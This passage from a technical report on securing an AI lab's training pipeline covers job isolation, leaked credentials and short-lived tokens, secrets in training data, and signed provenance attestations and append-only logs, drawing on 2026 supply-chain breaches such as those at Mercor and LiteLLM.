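| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Prompt security fixes, clean machines and limits on outgoing connections |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Separate accounts for each job, a separate signing job and approval by two people |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | Reserved machines, confidential computing and strict physical security |
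| 5 | Top-priority operations by those states | Networks with no outside connection and specially designed hardware |

A lab also needs the controls from all the lower levels, because confidential computing is of little use if anyone on the internet can submit a job.

The ShadowRay attackers searched widely for open servers, so level 2 would probably have been enough to stop them. The SolarWinds intruders worked for a state intelligence service and stayed in the company's network for many months, which suggests that stopping them would have required level 4. RAND doubted that AI companies could reach level 5 without help from national security agencies.

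### The cost to research

Isolation can slow researchers down because they can't install a missing package from the internet halfway through a job, look at a colleague's files on a shared disk or reuse yesterday's cache. There is little good evidence on how much research a lab loses as a result. GitHub acknowledged that its new limits on caching would make caching worse for a small set of jobs, but didn't say by how much.

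Starting each job on a clean machine slows short jobs the most. If the machine takes five minutes to start, it adds about 0.02% to a three-week run but doubles the length of a five-minute test. An engineer who runs 20 such tests a day would spend 100 minutes waiting. A lab can shorten the wait by keeping a few clean machines ready, though idle GPUs are expensive.

Inconvenient controls also tend to go unused. Chaudhuri and colleagues give the example of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, which lets developers sign their uploads. Few do, probably because managing the keys takes effort. Engineers who find an isolated cluster too awkward may likewise copy data to an unprotected machine.

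A lab can ease the change by introducing restrictions gradually. GitHub plans to let users of its firewall record outgoing traffic before blocking any of it, so that they can base the list of permitted addresses on the addresses their jobs use. The invented lab could do the same during a short trial run.

A lab could also keep a less restricted cluster for early experiments, as long as nothing made there can enter the registry. If an experiment works, the lab repeats it in the isolated pipeline from approved data and code. Repeating a small experiment takes a few hours, but a three-week run should start in the isolated pipeline because few labs would want to repeat it.

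This arrangement doesn't suit researchers who need the full-size model, for example to study its internal activity. Moving the weights to the open cluster would expose them to theft, so these researchers have to work under the same restrictions as the training run. The objection is strongest for them because their work often consists of many short experiments.

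## Keeping credentials out of runs, logs, data and checkpoints

Even a well-isolated job needs credentials to read its shards and save its checkpoints. These are secrets, meaning pieces of data that give access to whoever holds them. The invented lab has four main kinds:

- Cloud keys let a program read or change stored files and start machines.
- Registry tokens let it publish packages, container images or models.
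- Signing keys let it sign files in the lab's name.
- Model-provider keys let it send requests to another company's model at the lab's expense, for example to generate synthetic data.

### How a pipeline leaks its secrets

Many jobs receive their secrets as environment variables, named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. This keeps keys out of the code, but every library in the job can read the keys. Wiz counted at least 14 AI hosting and development platforms that reported security incidents between October and early November 2026, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Public reports show a pattern of attacks on environment variables, though Wiz found no common flaw and too little evidence to blame one group.

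One of the platforms was Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies. On 6 October it discovered that an intruder had used the company's internal credentials to read the environment variables of some customers' evaluation jobs. An evaluation job may need to read only one checkpoint, but a key stored in its environment can give access to much more.

Secrets also end up in files that engineers share. A notebook stores code together with its output, so if an engineer prints a job's settings to find a bug, the saved output can still contain a key after she removes it from the code. Container images can also retain deleted keys because they consist of layers, each holding the files that one build step changed. If one step copies in a key and the next deletes it, the key remains in the earlier layer, and anyone who can download the image can extract it. Build tools can avoid this by making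 a secret available to a single step without saving it in the image.

Experiment trackers often record all of a run's settings, including storage addresses, and some of those addresses contain an access token. Training code may save the same settings inside each checkpoint so that the run can resume. A lab that publishes the checkpoint would then publish the token too. The settings should therefore refer to each secret only by name, and the job should look up its value when needed.

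Logs of AI agents are harder to keep free of credentials, because they record whatever the agent reads. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, gave Fireworks a key to a read-only storage bucket containing logs of its agent's sessions. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reports that Fireworks exposed the key and an attacker copied the logs, some of which contained customers' credentials. The attacker used these to get into some of Cursor's internal tools, and found more credentials there that users had sent to Cursor's support staff. On 29 October the attacker used a stolen internal credential to place a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace. It stayed there for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users.

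The original key could only read one bucket, which is about as narrow as most labs would make it. But a key also gives a thief the access of any other keys it exposes. The lab should remove secrets from agent logs before storing the logs, especially if it plans to train on them or share them with a supplier.

### The breach at Mercor

Attackers published versions of LiteLLM in March 2026. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that these versions may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. Users of these versions included Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies.

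Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have taken Mercor's data and published samples. It wasn't clear how the gang had obtained the data, and Mercor didn't answer specific questions about the claim, according to Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). Mercor published its findings on 25 June in a public update (Mercor, 2026) and in letters to affected people (Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach*, 2026). The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) has the most detailed list of what was allegedly taken, based on court filings and the hackers' own claims.

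| Subject | What Mercor confirmed | What others claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The theft | An intruder had access to some systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data | Lapsus$ claimed up to 4 TB |
| Experts | A "very limited subset" of nearly five million had sensitive information affected | A 211 GB user database and about 3 TB of interview recordings and identity documents; a lawsuit put the number of people exposed at over 40,000 |
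| Customers | The effect on their information was "very limited" | Unconfirmed reports that datasets and details of secret AI projects had leaked |
| Source code | Nothing specific | 939 GB |

The two columns don't necessarily contradict each other, since 40,000 people are less than 1% of five million. But the samples Lapsus$ published don't prove it had all 4 TB, and Mercor has an interest in describing the damage as small.

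Mercor didn't identify the credentials that the intruder used. PyPI quarantined the malicious versions within hours, but the intruder had access to Mercor's systems for about six days, which suggests that stolen credentials or some other lasting foothold mattered more than the package itself.

In early April WIRED reported that Meta had indefinitely paused all its work with Mercor, as Mint recounts. A Meta spokesperson later confirmed the pause to the Wall Street Journal, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta then ended the relationship after a security review. That report is hard to reconcile with the claim in Mercor's June update that all frontier labs had increased their work with the company, unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier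 lab. OpenAI investigated the incident but continued its projects. The breach doesn't seem to have deterred investors, since Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, describes talks in July at twice the company's October 2025 valuation.

A lab that handles its own credentials perfectly can still be exposed through a supplier. Mercor says the effect on its customers was small because many have the experts work on the customer's own platform. The invented lab could do the same, so that a break-in at the supplier would expose less of the lab's data and instructions.

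### Replacing stored keys with short-lived tokens

The training job in the invented run doesn't need to store a cloud key at all. It can prove its identity and receive a temporary token instead:

1. The cluster's control system gives the job a signed identity statement. It contains the name of the cluster, the job's account, the run, the service that may accept the statement and a time after which it is invalid.
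2. The job sends the statement to the storage provider's token service.
3. The token service checks the signature with the cluster's public key and compares the details with a rule that the lab wrote beforehand, such as "run 12 may read the approved shards".
4. If they match, the service returns a token that allows only this and expires in an hour.
5. The job uses the token to read shards and repeats the exchange before it expires.

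Over a three-week run, the job repeats this exchange at least 504 times just to keep its read permission, and it uses separate tokens to save checkpoints. Malicious code that copies the job's memory finds only credentials that will soon expire.

If the lab's rule for the exchange accepts any job on the cluster, an engineer's test job can get the same token as the training run. Anyone who steals the cluster's private key can sign identity statements for any job, so the key should stay in the control system, where no job can read it.

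The table compares two credentials that would both let the training job do its work.

| | Permanent administrator key | One-hour token for reading approved shards |
|---|---|---|
| Can read | All data, checkpoints, logs and stored secrets | 20 TB of approved shards |
| Can change | Everything, including the model registry | Nothing |
| Works for | As long as nobody revokes it | At most one hour |
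| Lasting damage | The thief can create new accounts that survive the key's revocation | Copies of any shards the thief downloaded |

Some services accept only ordinary stored keys. For these, *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) recommends limiting what each key can do and which networks it works from. It also reports that an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data in a separate cloud environment Uber had built for Fireworks, and that Uber's alerts never fired. A network restriction would stop someone using a stolen key from elsewhere, but not an attacker working from the supplier's machines.

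### What a thief can do before a token expires

Wiz traced two model-provider keys that attackers had stolen through one of the breached platforms. Infobae reports that somebody tested each key 30 minutes after the theft. A one-hour token stolen at a random moment would have about a 50% chance of still working by then.

Key expiry would still have prevented nearly all of the damage. On the fourth day, somebody began using one key heavily, making about 800,000 calls to Amazon's model service in 30 hours. The other key had restrictions, but after seven days somebody used it to make about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours, and over a million of them succeeded. The two cases cost more than $100,000 at list prices. The thieves were apparently reselling access, which takes time to organise.

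Stealing the model can be much faster, since copying the finished 14 GB of weights takes 14 seconds at 1 GB per second. In an hour, the same connection could carry 3.6 TB, or 18% of the training shards. Automated malware such as the Shai-Hulud worms also doesn't have to wait for a person to test the key.

Malicious code running inside the job can use the exchange to get a new token every hour until the lab stops the job. Expiry therefore works best against credentials that somebody has copied and taken elsewhere. While the malware is running, narrow permissions protect the lab, because the malware can't use tokens that only allow reading shards to replace a checkpoint, however many it gets.

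Limits on the rate of use can help with both problems. The first of Wiz's stolen keys received 14 to 120 calls a day before the heavy use began, then averaged 640,000 a day. A spending cap would have stopped the heavy use within minutes, though it wouldn't have been triggered by the single test call. For the invented run, the lab could set an alert for any account that reads shards much faster than training needs them.

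### Revoking every exposed key at once

Mercor says it now rotates all its credentials, replacing them on a regular schedule. Rotation limits how long a thief can use a stolen key if nobody notices the theft, but not by much. If a lab replaces a key every 30 days, a thief can use it for 15 days on average, more than twice as long as the intruder had at Mercor. Once a lab knows of a theft, it has to revoke the key so that the service immediately stops accepting it.

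Revoking exposed keys one after another can fail completely. After the first break-in at Trivy, Aqua Security replaced its credentials over several days in early March. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* reports that the company later acknowledged the attackers could have used a still-valid token to steal the new credentials. This may be how they kept the access they needed for the attack of 19 March. LiteLLM's failure to revoke a key contributed to its second malicious release in October.

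Suppose the invented lab discovers a malicious package in its training image. It should assume that the thief has every secret that any job using the image could read, and work in this order:

1. Stop the jobs and block their accounts from getting new tokens.
2. Revoke all the exposed credentials together, beginning with any that can create others.
3. Find and remove accounts or keys that the thief has created.
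4. Reinstall the machines from a clean image, and only then issue new credentials.

Issuing new credentials before the machines are clean would expose them to the same malware. Researchers at the security company Sonatype advised LiteLLM's users that rebuilding affected systems may be safest.

This stops the training run, but the lab can resume from the last checkpoint, so it loses only a few hours of training plus the time it takes to rebuild. Replacing keys gradually in the background could let the thief stay for the rest of the run. The lab can't revoke a key it has forgotten about, so it needs a list of every secret, the jobs that can read it and the person who can revoke it. David recommends practising how to cut off a supplier quickly.

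Some temporary tokens can't be revoked individually because the service checks only their signature and expiry time. If one is stolen, it can be used until it expires, so a lifetime of an hour is safer than a day. Revoking a stolen signing key also casts doubt on everything the lab has already signed with it. Signing with a short-lived identity avoids the need to keep such a key.

### Secrets in the training data

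Web pages contain other people's secrets too. *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes a scan of the December 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many labs use for training. Leon's company, Truffle Security, searched 2.67 billion pages with its own scanner and found 11,908 live secrets, meaning ones the scanner could use to log in to the relevant service. They appeared on 2.76 million pages, or about one page in 1,000.

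At that rate, about 4 million of the 4 billion documents in the invented run would contain a working key, or roughly four per shard. The real number is probably much lower. Despite the article's title, Leon scanned the raw archive, not DeepSeek's own dataset, and labs usually filter such archives heavily. Many of the keys were in the pages' HTML and JavaScript, which a lab discards if it keeps only the readable text. A lab that also trains on source code would discard fewer keys.

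These secrets matter to the lab because language models can memorise text and repeat it word for word, especially text that occurs many times. Leon found that 63% of the secrets were on more than one page, and one key appeared 57,029 times. A model is much more likely to memorise that key than a password that appears only once. Removing duplicate documents doesn't solve the problem, because the same key can appear on thousands of different pages.

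If a model has memorised a key, anyone who can query the model might extract it, and anyone with a copy of the weights can try as often as they like. Before release, the lab can give the model the text that came before a known key and see whether it completes the key. If it doesn't, that is only weak evidence that the key can't be extracted, since a different prompt might still work. Revoking the key is the surest remedy because it makes the memorised copy useless, but the lab can't revoke someone else's key. Truffle Security had the same problem with keys belonging to about 12,000 website owners. It contacted the companies that had issued the most affected keys, and together they revoked or replaced several thousand.

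Leon also suspects that such examples teach models to write keys directly into code. He didn't test this on a model, and he acknowledges that other training also affects what models write. If he is right, expired and fake keys are as harmful in this way as live ones, because a model can't tell them apart.

### Scanning and removal before training

Secret scanners look for known formats, such as the fixed prefix that some companies put on every key, and for long strings that look random. Some scanners then try to log in with what they find. A successful login nearly rules out a false alarm, but this test misses expired keys, keys for services the scanner doesn't support, and private keys that don't belong to any online account.

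Truffle Security's scan gives a minimum number of live secrets but not a miss rate, because nobody knows how many secrets the archive contained. A lab can estimate its own scanner's miss rate by planting a few thousand dummy keys in a sample of documents and counting how many the scanner finds. The result applies only to the kinds of key the lab planted. A scanner that caught 90% of the keys in 4 million affected documents would leave keys in about 400,000 of them.

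The lab should remove anything in the training data that looks like a secret, without logging in to test whether it works. Logging in with strangers' keys may be illegal, and a false alarm usually removes only a random-looking string. The lab can replace each match with a placeholder and keep the rest of the document. This removes too much from some material, such as lists of file digests or cryptography tutorials, so engineers should check a sample of what the scanner removed.

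The lab should scan for secrets before it computes its data manifest. In reinforcement learning, it should scan each block of answers before storing it. The scanner's report should record only the type and location of each secret, because a report that lists the secrets in full would give a thief many possible keys in one file.

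## Provenance attestations and append-only logs

So far, the invented lab has a data manifest, a lockfile, a container image and a set of job permissions, but none of these connects the finished 14 GB model to the inputs that produced it. An attestation can make that connection. It is a signed statement about an artifact identified by its digest, such as "this model came from this data and this code". An append-only log then makes it hard for anyone, including the lab, to alter or withdraw the statement unnoticed.

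### Who makes the claim

Training logs, bills of materials, provenance records and attestations can contain much of the same information. They differ in who makes the claim and what it takes to forge one.

| Record | Contents | Who usually makes the claim | Who can forge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training log | Errors, hardware faults and settings during the run | The training code | Anyone who can run code in the job or edit the log |
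| Bill of materials | A list of components, such as datasets, starting weights and libraries | The developer, by hand or with a tool | Anyone who can edit the file |
| Provenance record | Where, how and from what inputs somebody made the artifact | The build platform or the developer | Anyone who can edit the file, if it is unsigned |
| Attestation | Any claim about an artifact, with a signature | Whoever controls the signing key | Only someone with the key, though the signer can still lie |

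The categories overlap because a lab can put a bill of materials or a provenance record inside an attestation. Signing the attestation then limits who can forge it.

An AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, adds datasets, models and training settings to the usual list of software. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) criticise two earlier approaches. A format proposed by the company Manifest Cyber has no digests or signatures, so its accuracy depends on the developer's honesty. A tool called ALOHA compiles the list from the metadata of models already on Hugging Face, so it can't verify that the developer trained a model as the metadata describes.

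The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends that developers sign their claims about a model. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) distinguishes claims about the model's digest, how it was made, and its properties, such as a test score. Every claim includes the identity of the person or system making it. A user decides whether to trust that identity before checking the signature. If a claim later proves false, the user can stop trusting whoever made it.

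An attestation signed at the end of training covers the model before an insider can alter it on the way to the registry. CoSAI also considers a second attestation at publication worthwhile, because it shows that the model went through the approved release process.

### An attestation for the invented run

in-toto is an open framework for signing records of each step in a supply chain. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines a statement with a subject, which identifies the artifact, and a predicate, which contains the claim. The example below uses SLSA's provenance format as the predicate. It shortens the digests and uses plain names where a real file would have web addresses.

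```json
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
  "subject": [
    {"name": "model-7b-final", "digest": {"sha256": "9c41..."}}
  ],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "lab pretraining job v3",
      "externalParameters": {
        "settingsFile": "run-12-settings",
        "randomSeed": "48213"
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
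        {"name": "data-manifest", "digest": {"sha256": "e07b..."}},
        {"name": "training-code", "digest": {"gitCommit": "51fa..."}},
        {"name": "container-image", "digest": {"sha256": "b6d2..."}},
        {"name": "run-12-settings", "digest": {"sha256": "30ce..."}}
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": {"id": "lab isolated training cluster"},
      "metadata": {
        "invocationId": "run-12",
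        "startedOn": "2026-09-01T08:00:00Z",
        "finishedOn": "2026-09-22T08:00:00Z"
      },
      "byproducts": [
        {"name": "training-log", "digest": {"sha256": "77a9..."}}
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

An outer envelope, not shown here, carries the signature.

| Field | What it means |
|---|---|
| `_type` and `predicateType` | The formats of the statement and of the claim inside it |
| `subject` | The finished model, identified by its digest |
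| `buildType` | The kind of job, which determines how to interpret the other fields |
| `externalParameters` | Choices made by the engineer who started the job |
| `resolvedDependencies` | Everything the job fetched, with digests |
| `builder` | The platform that ran the job and vouches for the record |
| `metadata` | The run's name, start and end |
| `byproducts` | Other files that investigators may need, such as logs |

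The digest of the data manifest covers all 1,000,000 shards, so the attestation stays short. SLSA likewise recommends moving the settings into a file and recording its digest, so a checker can compare one digest instead of dozens of values.

SLSA's builder field identifies all the hardware, software and people that a user has to trust for the record to be accurate. If a platform has a more secure and a less secure mode, each needs its own identity. In the invented lab, the isolated pipeline and the open cluster for experiments would therefore have different names, and preferably different keys so that someone who breaks into the open cluster can't sign for the isolated pipeline.

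A three-week run will probably crash at some point. Each restart is a new job with its own attestation, which should list as an input the checkpoint the job resumed from. Otherwise an attacker could replace the checkpoint between the two jobs without leaving a gap in the records.

Before a server loads the model, it can check the attestation as follows:

1. Verify the signature with a key that it trusts for this particular builder.
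2. Hash the model and compare the result with the subject's digest.
3. Confirm that the predicate is an SLSA provenance record.
4. Compare the build type and external parameters with the expected values, and reject any parameter it doesn't recognise.
5. Compare the digests of the inputs with the ones the lab approved.

The first four steps come from SLSA's recommendations. The fifth is especially important for a model, because an engineer could run the right job on the wrong data.

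### SLSA's build levels

SLSA's *Build* defines four levels, according to how hard it is to forge a provenance record.

| Level | Requirement | What it adds | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing | Any kind of tampering |
| 1 | The platform automatically records how it built the artifact | Catches mistakes, such as using the wrong version of the code | Anyone can edit or invent the record |
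| 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the record | Detects changes made after the build | A malicious job may still be able to interfere with the record |
| 3 | The platform isolates jobs from one another and keeps the signing key away from them | Protects against tampering during the build by other users or with stolen credentials | The platform's own administrators can tamper with the build or record |

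Older guides mention a level 4, which SLSA dropped when it separated builds from source code. Version 1.2, released in November 2025, added a set of levels for source code (SLSA, 2025). SLSA's *Current activities* describes two further sets in draft. One would use hardware to check the machines that run builds, and the other would record how an organisation takes in its dependencies.

From level 2 upwards, the platform has to produce the record, because one produced by the user's script is not reliable. If the script in the invented run signed the attestation, the training job would have to hold the signing key. A malicious library could then train the model on altered shards and still record the approved manifest's digest.

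The cluster's control plane can record provenance more reliably than the job can, because jobs can't alter it. It received the settings and started the container image, so it can record both without relying on the job. The storage system can confirm which shards it sent. SLSA lets the job report the digest of its own output. This adds little risk, since malicious code in control of the job could produce a malicious model and report its digest truthfully.

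An attestation can be accurate even if the model has been compromised. If a malicious library in the approved image changes the training data in memory, the attestation will still correctly list the approved shards and image. But once someone discovers the library, the lab can search its attestations to find every model trained with that image.

Even SLSA level 3 leaves gaps that matter more for training than for ordinary software. It requires only a best effort at listing the inputs, so a record could omit an entire dataset, and it allows the job to use the internet. A lab that wants a complete list has to block the job's access to anything outside its manifest.

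Manual changes during the run are another problem, because at level 3 the record must include every way an outsider can influence the build. If an engineer lowers the learning rate through a remote console in the second week, the platform has to record that change as a parameter. The simplest solution is to stop the job, edit the settings file and start a new job from the last checkpoint.

Level 3 protects against an employee who can only submit jobs. The most serious gap is that, according to SLSA, it doesn't cover a malicious insider who controls the platform. Software companies often build on a platform run by somebody else, such as GitHub, but the invented lab runs its own cluster, so its administrators could start a modified job and have the control plane sign a false record.

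### Atlas and AIBoMGen

Spoczynski and colleagues designed Atlas for a lab that doesn't trust the company running its machines. A program called an attestation client runs in a separate container beside the training job. It hashes every artifact that enters or leaves the job and records changes to the weights and settings. The job runs in a virtual machine with encrypted memory, and the client signs its record with a key that the protected hardware generates.

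Each record includes the digests of its inputs' records, so a verifier can trace a fine-tuned model back to the original model and then to the training data. The records go into a log built on Rekor, Sigstore's log software. The log also contains known-good digests, and Atlas checks an artifact against them before using it.

In preliminary tests, Atlas slowed training by less than 8%, mostly because it had to generate records. At 8%, a three-week run would take about 40 hours longer. Caching and parallel processing cut the time needed to check records by up to half.

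These figures may not apply to large training runs. Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas by fine-tuning two kinds of existing model, BERT and a model that ranks search results. The prototype relied on protection built into Intel processors, and support for attesting GPUs was still poor. They left coordinating many protected machines to future work, but the hypothetical run in this report needs 32. Their security analysis also relies on reasoning, not on attempts to break the system.

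AIBoMGen, a prototype training platform from Ghent University and the research institute imec, runs without special hardware. Users can upload a dataset, a model and some settings, but not a training script. The platform chooses from a few workflows approved by its operators, runs the training in a container, and hashes the inputs and outputs. It then produces a signed bill of materials and an in-toto record for every job, so nobody can skip this step.

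Vandendriessche and colleagues measured how long generating the record took on one computer with a consumer GPU. It averaged 0.35 to 0.39 seconds, whether the training took 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. This added 3% to the running time of the shortest jobs and less than 0.2% to that of the longest.

The time stayed constant because the longer jobs reread the same data, so there were no more files to hash. Hashing a larger dataset would take longer. It could take hours for the invented run's 20 TB, so 0.4 seconds is a poor guide for that run. According to its published description, AIBoMGen hashes its files after training ends, so it could miss a swap-and-restore attack like the one on SolarWinds.

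Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge other limits of AIBoMGen. A poisoned dataset passes the platform's checks if it is in the right format. An uploaded model file might contain code that runs when the platform loads it, so the ban on user scripts doesn't keep out all user code. The platform signs every record with the same key, so an attacker who stole it could forge any record, and there is no public log where anyone might notice the forgeries.

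The platform also scans its container images with Trivy, which attackers compromised two months after the paper appeared. Nothing suggests that they reached AIBoMGen, but the example shows that a user who trusts a builder also has to trust the tools it uses.

### What a fixed workflow costs

AIBoMGen's records are easy to interpret because the platform can only run a few known programs, so a verifier who trusts the platform knows what happened to the data. With an ordinary SLSA attestation, the verifier knows which code ran but still has to judge whether that code was safe.

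The restriction would also rule out the invented run. The prototype supports only TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and only models that sort inputs into categories or predict numbers. Researchers who want to try a new kind of model must wait for the operators to review and add it. Vandendriessche and colleagues accept this loss of freedom in exchange for stronger guarantees, and argue that letting users run their own code would fundamentally undermine trust in the platform.

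It seems possible to allow arbitrary training code and still be assured that the record is authentic. In AIBoMGen, the same worker trains the model and signs the record, so malicious training code might well interfere with the signature. At SLSA level 3, however, the signing key is somewhere the job can't reach, and the platform can attest to the digest of any code it runs. Users who allow arbitrary code still lose the assurance that the code did something sensible.

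For most labs, a better compromise would be to run experiments on an open cluster and final runs on an isolated pipeline that accepts only training code two people have reviewed. The workflow would then be fixed in practice during each final run but could change between runs. AIBoMGen's stricter approach suits a company that fine-tunes a few standard models on customers' data, because those customers rarely need to supply their own code.

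Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest adding protected hardware later so that users can run more of their own scripts. The hardware would help prove which script ran and keep outsiders from interfering, but somebody would still have to read the script.

### How a log detects rewriting

A lab can still delete or replace an attestation after signing it. Suppose the lab finds out that run 12 used data it had no right to use. It could delete the attestation, sign a new one with a different manifest, and give an auditor the new version, whose signature would also be valid.

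An append-only log makes this kind of substitution detectable. The log's operator arranges the entries in a Merkle tree, the same structure that reduces a data manifest to one digest. After adding entries, the operator signs a log head, which contains the number of entries, the root of the tree and the time. Anyone who keeps an old log head can check whether the operator has since changed any of the entries covered by that head.

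Suppose the log has four entries on Monday: the data manifest, the container image and the attestations for two checkpoints. By Friday it has three more: another checkpoint, the final model and its test results. Let h₁ to h₇ be the digests of the entries, and let H(a, b) be the hash of a joined to b. The two roots are:

R₄ = H( H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄) )

R₇ = H( R₄, H( H(h₅, h₆), h₇ ) )

An auditor saved Monday's log head, so she knows R₄. On Friday the operator sends her the new log head and a consistency proof, which in this case is a single digest:

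x = H( H(h₅, h₆), h₇ )

She computes H(R₄, x) and compares it with R₇, which she can do without seeing any of the entries. If the two values match, the first four entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order.

Suppose that on Wednesday an administrator replaced the data manifest. This changes h₁, and therefore changes the root of the tree's left half from R₄ to a different value, R₄′. The root of the whole tree is now H(R₄′, x). To pass the auditor's check, the administrator would have to find a digest y for which H(R₄, y) equals H(R₄′, x). Finding two different inputs with the same SHA-256 digest isn't practical.

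The proof is short because the first four entries form a complete tree, which becomes the left half of the larger one. If the auditor had saved the log head at three entries, the proof would contain four digests: h₃, h₄, H(h₁, h₂) and x. She would use h₃ and H(h₁, h₂) to reconstruct the old root, then all four to reconstruct the new one. For a log with a million entries, a consistency proof contains at most 21 digests, or 672 bytes.

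A membership proof shows that an entry is in the log, and works as it does for a data manifest. For the final model's attestation, entry 6, the operator sends h₅, h₇ and R₄, and the auditor checks that hashing them with h₆ produces R₇. A server could require this proof before loading a model. An attacker with a stolen key would then have to put the forged attestation in the log, where the lab could find it.

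### Witnesses

These proofs don't prevent the operator from keeping two logs. One could contain the real manifest and the other a cleaned-up version for auditors. Each would grow consistently, so an auditor who saw only one would find nothing wrong.

Witnesses make it much harder for a log operator to rewrite the log or show different users conflicting versions. A witness is an independent organisation that stores the last log head it saw. When the operator presents a new one, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs the new head only if the proof is valid. Users then reject any log head without enough witness signatures.

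The number of signatures users should require depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest. Suppose there are n witnesses and users require k signatures. Two conflicting log heads need k signatures each, so at least 2k − n witnesses must have signed both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. With five witnesses and a threshold of three, a single dishonest witness is enough to support two versions of the log. Raising the threshold to four increases that number to three, but then users can't accept a new head if two witnesses are offline.

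Spoczynski and colleagues assume that whoever runs the log in Atlas is honest, and they suggest that either model vendors or independent parties might run it. A vendor has a reason to hide embarrassing entries, so its log needs outside witnesses more than most logs do.

A lab may not want to publish its attestations, since they could reveal its suppliers or the timing of its next release. SLSA recommends publishing a digest of the attestation and a pointer to where the attestation is stored. The lab can then show the full document to an auditor, who checks that it matches the digest. Outsiders can still see how often the lab adds entries to the log.

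### Other places to keep records

Most labs already have platform logs, in which their cloud provider or build service records who did what. These logs are useful, but somebody with enough access can delete them, as an attacker did with LiteLLM's workflow records in October 2026, in a separate attack from the one in March. Write-once storage is a stronger option because it prevents anyone from changing or deleting a file until a chosen date.

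| | Ordinary platform log | Write-once storage | Append-only log with witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an administrator remove an entry? | Often yes | Not before the chosen date, if the lab has set it up properly | Yes, from the operator's own copy |
| Can an outsider detect the removal? | Usually not | Only with help from the storage provider | Yes, because the consistency check fails |
| Does the entry itself survive? | No | Yes | Only if someone kept a copy |

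SLSA overstates the protection that transparency logs such as Rekor provide when it describes them as guaranteed to be immutable. An operator can still wipe the disks, and saved log heads would expose the loss but couldn't restore the entries. The hypothetical lab should therefore keep its attestations in write-once storage to preserve them. It should also put their digests in a log with outside witnesses, so that people outside the lab can check that the attestations haven't changed.

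### False claims and unread logs

Log operators don't check whether a claim is true before recording it. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a security company founder's proposal that expired in October 2026 without becoming a standard, includes a sample record for a training dataset. In it, the company that trains the model reports that all the data is licensed and that screening flagged no poisoned documents. The company's signature proves only that it made these claims, and a log proves only that the company hasn't changed them since.

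The log entry still has some value. If a court later finds that much of the data was unlicensed, the lab can't deny what it claimed or pretend that it had warned its customers. It can't remove the false entry either, so it has to add a correction, and anyone who reads the log will see both.

Some claims are also easier to check than others. An auditor with access to the data can recompute the manifest's digest, and anyone with the model can repeat a test to confirm the score. A claim that no documents were poisoned is much harder to verify, because the screening may have missed some. Sharif's record includes the screening method and date, so a reader can at least judge how far to trust the result.

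SLSA notes that "provenance doesn't do anything unless somebody inspects it", and the same is true of logs. If the lab's servers load models without checking their attestations, an attacker can bypass the whole system. If the servers check attestations but nobody watches the log, a thief with the signing key can publish a forged attestation and have it accepted.

The invented lab could automate most of the monitoring. A small program running outside the training cluster could compare each new log entry that carries the lab's signature with a list of the lab's own jobs, and raise an alarm if no job matches. The thief would have until the alarm to get the forged model into use, so checking hourly is much better than checking monthly.

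### Who asks for such records

NIST, the US standards agency, published *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* in 2024 as a supplement to its general guidance on secure software. It recommends that developers track the provenance of a model and of the libraries and pipelines used to build it. It also recommends tracking the provenance of training data where the origin is known, and documenting which data has no known origin. The guidance is voluntary and leaves the choice of format to the developer.

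The two main formats for software bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for AI models and datasets. Sharif objects that both record a model's history without cryptographic verification. That criticism is fair for many files in these formats, but CycloneDX allows signatures, and AIBoMGen puts one inside the file. Low adoption is a bigger obstacle. Vandendriessche and colleagues cite a survey in which only about half of respondents were familiar with software bills of materials, and they report that tools for the AI versions are still scarce.

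The EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document the type and provenance of their training data since 2 August 2025, and these rules would probably apply to the invented model. The Act also requires technical documentation and automatic event logs for high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed those duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

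Sharif maps his chain of attestations to several articles of the Act, including the one on event logs. The mapping is his own and fits loosely, because the event-log article covers what a system does in operation, not how it was trained. Vandendriessche and colleagues more modestly suggest that signed bills of materials could help a company demonstrate compliance. The Act doesn't require the documentation to be signed or placed in a log, so a lab could comply with an accurate document typed by hand, which would not reach even level 1 of SLSA.

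## Signed checkpoints and registry entries

An attestation can describe how a lab made its model, but a server still has to confirm that the files on its disk are that model. The lab signs the files so that the server can check them. It also needs a registry entry that links the model's name to those exact files, because a valid signature doesn't show which of the lab's many signed checkpoints the server should load.

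### The OpenSSF format

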